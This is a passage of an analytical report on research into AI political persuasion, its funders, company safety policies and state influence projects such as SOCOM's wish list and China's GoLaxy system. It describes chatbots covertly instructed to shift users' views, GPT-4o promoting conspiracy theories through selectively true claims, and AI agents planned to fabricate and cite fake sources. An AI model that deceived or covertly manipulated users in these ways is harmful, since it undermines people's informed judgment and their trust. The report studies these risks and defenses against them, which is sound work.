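These experiments also count any move toward the model's side as a success, whether or not the person ends up with a better-founded opinion. To address this problem, *DeliberationBench (2026)* compares the changes in opinion that six models produce with those in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens learn about an issue and then discuss it.

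### Eight weeks of hints

In nearly all these studies, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

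The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 12 points. The larger shift is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the small effect of hidden persuasion.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to the service. But the rarity of mentions explains only part of the gap. Among users whose chatbots did argue the point because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. That is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, where the chatbot made a sustained argument instead of a remark during a chat about something like household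 bills.

Timing may also have widened the gap, since people gave their opinions right after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. This supports the timing explanation, but the effect is still less than a third of that of the open conversation.

Users in the hidden persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, a drawback for whoever ran the service. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately mild instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might persuade users more effectively. But they also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and ordinary users might give a chatbot fewer chances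 to persuade them.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that AI persuades people in the real world as it does in studies. The field experiment is the best support for this view. But real campaigns don't randomly assign their audiences, and secret ones don't publish results, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Velez and colleagues note that even a shift as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

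### Warnings, corrections and labels

Fewer researchers have tested ways to protect people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short warning before a political conversation that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no clear difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

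The warnings prevented a shift of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The percentage makes the benefit sound larger than it was because the models did not move opinions very far on some issues. People read the warnings just before the conversation, and a notice that chatbot users saw once, months earlier, would probably have less effect.

Costello and colleagues tested two other defenses in their research on conspiracy theories. They told one model to argue only with accurate claims and had another correct false claims after the conversation. The table lists these results beside those for the warnings, in points on a 100-point scale.

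| Defense | Result | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a political conversation | About 2 points less persuasion | Randomly assigned groups |
| Telling the model to use only accurate claims | About 7 points less persuasion | Two separately recruited groups |
| Conversation against a conspiracy theory | Belief 11 to 13 points lower | Before and after |
| Correction after a model promoted a theory | Belief 15 to 19 points lower | Before and after |

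The corrections had the largest effect, and left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But participants also read a notice that the AI had probably misled them, so the correcting conversation can't account for the whole effect. The correction also came within minutes, from a model that had the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a stranger's chatbot would seldom get such help. People who are unsure about a conspiracy theory may also change their minds more easily than people with settled political views, which would make the warnings look weaker by comparison.

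Whoever runs the model decides whether to instruct it to be accurate. Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by about 4.6 points, partly by choosing true claims that suggested a false conclusion. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately could miss this.

Detecting AI-written messages could help a platform find and remove a covert campaign, but telling readers that AI wrote a message may not protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought the AI was human.

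Detectors also don't fit in the table, because researchers score them by how many messages they classify correctly. A detector that catches 80% of a campaign's posts could prevent most of the campaign's effect or almost none, depending on how many people read the other 20%. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see a feed with or without the detected posts and then compare their opinions.

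### The money and the models

The table lists six of the studies. It shows funders separately from the companies that supplied the models, because independently funded researchers can still depend on a company for the models they test.

| Study | Question | Declared funder or support | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | What makes AI persuasive? | UK government computing; Leverhulme Trust | Open models the team trained; OpenAI and xAI models |
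| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Can AI out-persuade experts? | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Can AI persuade people to act? | UK AI Security Institute, as employer of four authors | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Can AI promote conspiracy theories? | None stated | GPT-4o, including a version altered by the nonprofit FAR.AI; four companies' models through the service OpenRouter |
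| Orchinik and Rand, 2026 | Do warnings help? | Laude Institute | OpenAI and xAI |
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Does hidden persuasion work in ordinary use? | Coefficient Giving | DeepSeek and Anthropic |

No defense agency appears in the table. The British government supported or employed researchers on three of the studies, and private American funders paid for two. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, also funded *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue (2026)*. The funders' interests matched the research questions. A government body concerned with AI risks supported research on how persuasive AI can become, and the Laude Institute's grant for the study of warnings came from a program on civic discourse. As with the Pentagon's grants, this match alone doesn't show that the money shaped the questions.

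All six teams relied on models that companies had built, and this limited what they could do. Hackenburg's team trained open models to imitate successful conversations but could not do the same with most of the closed ones. Google replaced its Gemini model with a newer version while Costello's team was still collecting data.

Six hand-picked studies can't show who pays for the field as a whole. They leave out the voter experiments and the 2024 conspiracy study, and they aren't independent, since Hackenburg led three of them and David Rand was an author of three. Even six studies chosen at random would be weak evidence. If defense agencies funded one in five such studies, there would still be about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none of the six had defense funding.

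Defense agencies may also do this research without publishing it. The Pentagon had planned to fund similar work publicly, through Duke University trials on generative AI, but cancelled the trials in 2025. Still, the table shows that researchers can run large public experiments on AI persuasion without military money.

The UK AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most of the transcripts from its experiment involving the debaters. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labeled with how much each person's opinion changed to train a more persuasive model.

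## Who can direct AI persuasion and its countermeasures

The UK AI Security Institute can decide who reads its transcripts, but it needs companies to supply the models that generated them. A large persuasion experiment requires models, users, money and the right to keep the results private. AI companies come closest to having all four, and everyone else lacks at least one.

| Who | What they control | What they mostly want |
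|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Large budgets, secrecy, a say over what contractors publish | To influence foreign audiences and counter foreign campaigns |
| AI companies | Models, records of conversations, terms of use | Revenue, users' trust, few scandals |
| Public institutes | Grants, computing, some early access to models | Evidence about risks |
| Foundations | Grants | Progress on causes their donors choose |
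| Chinese party and government bodies | Contracts, censorship at home | Stability at home, influence abroad |
| Advertisers and political campaigns | Advertising budgets, results of their own tests | Sales and votes |

### What special operations wanted to buy

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) equips the military's special forces, including its psychological operations units. In August 2025 Biddle described a SOCOM list of technology the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. One item was a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) "to increase the scale of influence operations".

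SOCOM wanted software that would collect online posts, work out what was happening and write replies meant to "suppress dissenting arguments". The software would also write source material that friendly messages could cite, so an agent could publish an article under one name and quote it as evidence under another.

The command also wanted access to the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people trying to discredit its messages, so that the software could write messages aimed at them personally. Researchers at Graphika and Stanford did this kind of discrediting in 2022, and the passages Biddle quotes make no exception for them. Planners hoped to rehearse campaigns on "comprehensive models of entire societies", a more ambitious version of SocialSim. Nothing in the published tests suggests that such models would be reliable.

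SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard told Biddle that the Pentagon requires human oversight of its AI, and that the command's online influence operations follow US law and do not target the American public. In his statement, Lessard did not dispute any item on the list.

William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation defended the idea, saying that China and Russia already run AI-enabled campaigns and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". This is a good argument for automated detection, since nobody can read millions of posts by hand, but a weaker one for automated replies, because a defender can also expose a campaign or ask a platform to remove it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that offensive and defensive uses rely on the same technology, and that outsiders can hijack AI agents and divert them from their task.

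Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council doubted that the system would work. He said that Russia had automated some of its operations with poor results, and that planners who asked an AI about an unfamiliar country would probably get answers that matched what they already believed. Models have improved since he spoke, but the two campaigns that OpenAI rated as high-impact in October 2026 got much of their reach from real news outlets, and more automation would not have supplied that reach.

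### Buying a product or paying for research

No public contract for the influence system has turned up. SOCOM has kept looking at AI agents, though. In December 2025 it asked for information about their use in special operations in general (USSOCOM, 2025). CDO Magazine's *SOCOM Invites Third Parties to Showcase Agentic AI Capabilities* (2025) reports that it also invited developers to demonstrate their products at a Florida air force range in April 2026. In October 2026 the command made a prototype deal with Smack Technologies, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). The software is for planning joint military campaigns, and there is no public sign that these include influence campaigns.

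Propaganda support bought under a general contract might not be labeled as propaganda, so someone searching the budget for "influence" could easily miss it. Contracting slides from SOF Week, a special operations conference, list the Joint MISO Web Center among the headquarters offices that SOCOM's service contracts support. MISO, short for military information support operations, is the Pentagon's current name for psychological operations.

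Anyone could read the papers that came out of DARPA's social media program, but a company that sells finished software to SOCOM has no reason to publish how it works. Neither the company nor SOCOM has to train graduate students, either. Compared with funding open research, buying a finished product gets the buyer something usable sooner, but the buyer learns less about why it works and the public may learn nothing.

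A large buyer can change a technology without paying for any research. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, almost five times the estimated budget of DARPA's social media program. The contracts covered national security uses of AI in general. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes October 2026 guidance from the Pentagon's contracting office that applies President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" to AI purchases. If a company adjusts its main model to meet such rules, civilians who use that model get the adjusted version too. It isn't clear how anyone would apply a truth-seeking rule to a model bought for propaganda.

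### Three company policies

The leading AI companies publish policies on the most dangerous things their models might do. They disagree about whether persuasion belongs there.

In its first policy, in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting autonomously. A model at the highest risk level for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored "high" or above in any category with safeguards in place.

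In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of risk it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws on labeling the origin of content. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

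Persuasion could cause harm on that scale. Suppose a campaign talks 1% of a country's 50 million adults out of a vaccine. If half of those 500,000 people catch the disease, and 1% of those infected die when the vaccine would have saved them, the campaign has caused 2,500 deaths. But nobody could easily tell which of the dead had refused the vaccine because of the campaign, and the US military spread distrust of vaccines in 2020 without a chatbot. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger on measurement and novelty than on severity.

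The change matters because OpenAI takes on obligations for the risks it tracks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its policy requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development. A similar jump in persuasiveness would not trigger that requirement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks it can't yet measure well. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested more mildly in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

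Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by introducing a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lists harmful manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The company assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first outside release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers.

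Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions: no AI, an AI that researchers had told to steer them, or an AI without an explicit instruction to do so. The researchers measured participants' behavior, as well as their attitudes before and after. The third condition can show whether a model manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. The company calls the threshold "exploratory".

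Google's framework also allows it to release a model that crosses the threshold. In judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. This is reasonable for any single release, since blocking one model does little good if people can use another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the latest version as an improvement overall but criticizes it for relying on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

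The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The policy discusses manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its users or to the evidence about its own safety. A person using an obedient model to mislead voters is a different problem. Anthropic addresses concerns outside the policy through its usage rules and its research on social effects.

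These rules cover less than they seem to. OpenAI prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, yet researchers have used its models to argue for political positions in many experiments. That may be consistent with the policy if arguing openly with facts counts as persuasion rather than manipulation. But the models in the large British study produced many factual errors, and no company has publicly explained clearly how a biased argument differs from a manipulative one.

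### What the companies see

AI companies can observe propagandists at work, which outside researchers rarely can. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups had used its tools for covert campaigns, and that none had been particularly successful. Another OpenAI report described a user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to use ChatGPT to draft a status report. The draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province.

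The same operation also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor their use. Company reports are therefore good evidence that particular campaigns existed, but they don't reliably show how many there are. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Meta exposed an American campaign in 2022, but a company that sells to the Pentagon may be reluctant to do the same.

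### Grants from governments and foundations

Britain has made the largest public commitment of this kind, announcing an initial £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became the AI Security Institute. Persuasion is only one of the institute's subjects, and its share of the money is unknown. The institute can ask questions that a company might prefer to avoid, such as whether a model's most persuasive settings are also its least accurate, but it can't make a company hand over users' conversations.

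European money has gone mostly to work on disinformation in general. In 2021 the European Commission awarded more than €11 million for eight regional hubs where researchers and fact-checkers work together. Dividing the money this way maintains expertise in many languages, but it leaves each hub with less than many single DARPA teams received.

In 2019 the Knight Foundation, an American charity that supports journalism, committed nearly $50 million to research on technology and democracy. It awarded $5 million to Carnegie Mellon for a center led by Kathleen Carley and $3 million to Indiana University for the observatory that maintains Botometer. Both groups had already built their tools with military money. This is consistent with the idea that an early funder can shape a field long after its grants end, because later funders look for researchers with a record. It could also be that the military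 and Knight simply chose good researchers.

Grant sizes for the recent AI persuasion studies are harder to find. A foundation can easily afford an online experiment, but not a frontier model or a platform with a hundred million users. It can choose the research question, but it has to ask a company for access to the model or platform needed to answer it.

### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University professors, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, revealed nearly 400 pages of internal files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyzes public opinion. The files describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that would follow political debates, pick out influential people, write content for them and spread it through fake accounts. In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), the professors wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda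 has arrived* (2025) says, a little more cautiously, that the company "apparently" deployed campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The leaked files are strong evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell and to whom. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. One page lists clients including China's internet regulator and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. The company had 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records. For one week before the 2024 election, it tracked 634,448 items of online content.

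The GoLaxy files are much weaker evidence of what the system did. They describe it in pitch materials, apparently written for senior officials of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body that founded GoLaxy, and people pitching a product tend to exaggerate. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the files don't show whether GoLaxy used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they provide little information about today's models. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them.

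GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work on elections, but it removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it, which makes the denial less convincing. Former US officials said American spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence but had seen no evidence that the company ran operations in the United States.

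Reports disagree on even the best-known detail, the number of members of Congress profiled. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) says the company had profiles of at least 117 sitting members, while the *Times* says 117 current and former members. The Online Citizen describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which would be more than 500 people. The discrepancy may come from someone misreading the files.

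The pitch describes hundreds of automated accounts, but Doublethink Lab could confidently identify only four. There may be many more, since good fakes are hard to find, but *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the files mention trouble creating convincing personas and a shortage of money. *GoLaxy in the News* (The Wire China, 2025) gives a 2022 valuation of $44.2 million for the whole company, about what DARPA budgeted for its social media program. One campaign used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy. The campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy.

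According to Ohlberg, Chinese officials can damage their careers by letting public anger escalate, and since 2016 a central directive has made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly. Thousands of these units, including hospitals, courts and tax offices, buy software to monitor what people write about them. Many companies compete for this business, and some also sell systems for managing paid or volunteer commenters. Foreign influence is a sideline for most of these companies, but language models could help them expand it, because they have had trouble finding staff who write well in foreign languages.

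Some of the Chinese companies are spin-offs of state research institutes, and GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the institute it came from. American professors also start companies based on defense research, but an American company that wants to sell covert influence abroad has few customers besides the Pentagon. A Chinese company can support itself by selling to thousands of local offices and develop foreign propaganda as a side business.

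### Advertisers and political campaigns

Advertisers spend roughly $1 trillion a year worldwide, more than all the other groups combined spend on persuasion. They have an advantage over DARPA's researchers because they can measure their results by counting sales. But they have little reason to publish what they learn, and methods that sell shampoo may not change political beliefs.

Political campaigns test their messages as well. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues analyzed the complete archive of 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns had run through one testing company, with 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements worked better than others, but common theories about persuasion did not help much in predicting which. Testing is therefore useful, especially to campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement to millions of people.

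AI may reduce this advantage by making drafts and conversations cheap. OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for campaigning, but a campaign can run a small open model itself. The campaign would still need to get voters to talk to the model.

### Will defense agencies lead again?

The evidence for this forecast is that military agencies have paid for persuasion research in every period since the Second World War, and SOCOM's list shows that they still want the results.

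So far, open research doesn't suggest that the Pentagon is directing work on AI persuasion. It has cancelled its social science grants, and researchers have run large experiments on AI persuasion without declaring any military money. No new DARPA program on persuasive chatbots has turned up. DARPA was also more useful to researchers in 2011, when it could pay for data and shared testing. Researchers now most need frontier models and popular chatbots, and DARPA owns neither.

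The military is therefore unlikely to lead published science again in the next few years, but this is much weaker evidence about secret work. SOCOM's planning period ends between 2030 and 2032, and a successful purchase might never become public.

### The advantage of having the models and the users

The forecast that companies will lead has better support. A company with 100 million users could put 0.1% of them in an experiment and have 100,000 participants, more than in the large British study. If it split them evenly into two groups, the standard error of the difference, in standard deviations, would be

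√(1/50,000 + 1/50,000) ≈ 0.006

That is precise enough to reliably detect an effect about half the size of the one researchers found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The company could repeat the experiment every month, and it would own the conversations needed to train a more persuasive model.

Companies also decide how willing a model is to persuade. GPT-5.2 was less willing than its competitors to promote conspiracy theories, and a training decision can produce such a difference faster than any grant could.

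Whether companies want to use this power is less certain. A chatbot that pushes opinions may drive users away, as the field experiment with hidden hints suggested. Advertising gives companies a reason to try subtler methods. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT and promised they would not influence its answers. Open models also limit companies' control, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Companies will probably have the most influence over what AI persuasion can do, while governments and foundations continue to choose many of the questions that published research answers.

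### Who would pay for protection?

The third forecast is that counter-persuasion will be underfunded because nobody gains enough from it to pay for it. Suppose a service that detects covert campaigns costs $10 million a year and is worth $1 to each of 50 million people, or five times its cost in total. If a platform gains only a tenth of that value, by keeping users who would otherwise have left, it gets $5 million and won't buy the service. Candidates have more reason to pay for persuasion because they keep all the votes it wins them.

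There is plenty of evidence that protection against online influence is short of money. The *Times* reports that the Trump administration dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency that warned the public about foreign campaigns. According to Lawfare, social media companies have cut the staff who look for coordinated accounts, which makes detection harder. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2026) blames funding cuts for the closure of Asia Fact Check Lab, a unit of the US-funded Radio Free Asia. One practitioner quoted in the editorial fears that Taiwan will be left "doing autopsies" on attacks that have already succeeded.

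The explanation is weaker than the prediction. The American teams had a buyer, the federal government, which stopped paying for political reasons. Some buyers also gain a lot from protection. Taiwan's government wants to protect its own elections, and AI companies don't want propagandists to embarrass them. But each buyer tends to pay for the protection that helps it most. OpenAI, for example, looks for misuse of ChatGPT but has much less reason to look for misuse of DeepSeek.

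Money isn't always the obstacle to using a countermeasure. The short warning that roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political opinions would cost almost nothing to display, but the company running the chatbot would have to agree to tell users that it might be trying to persuade them.
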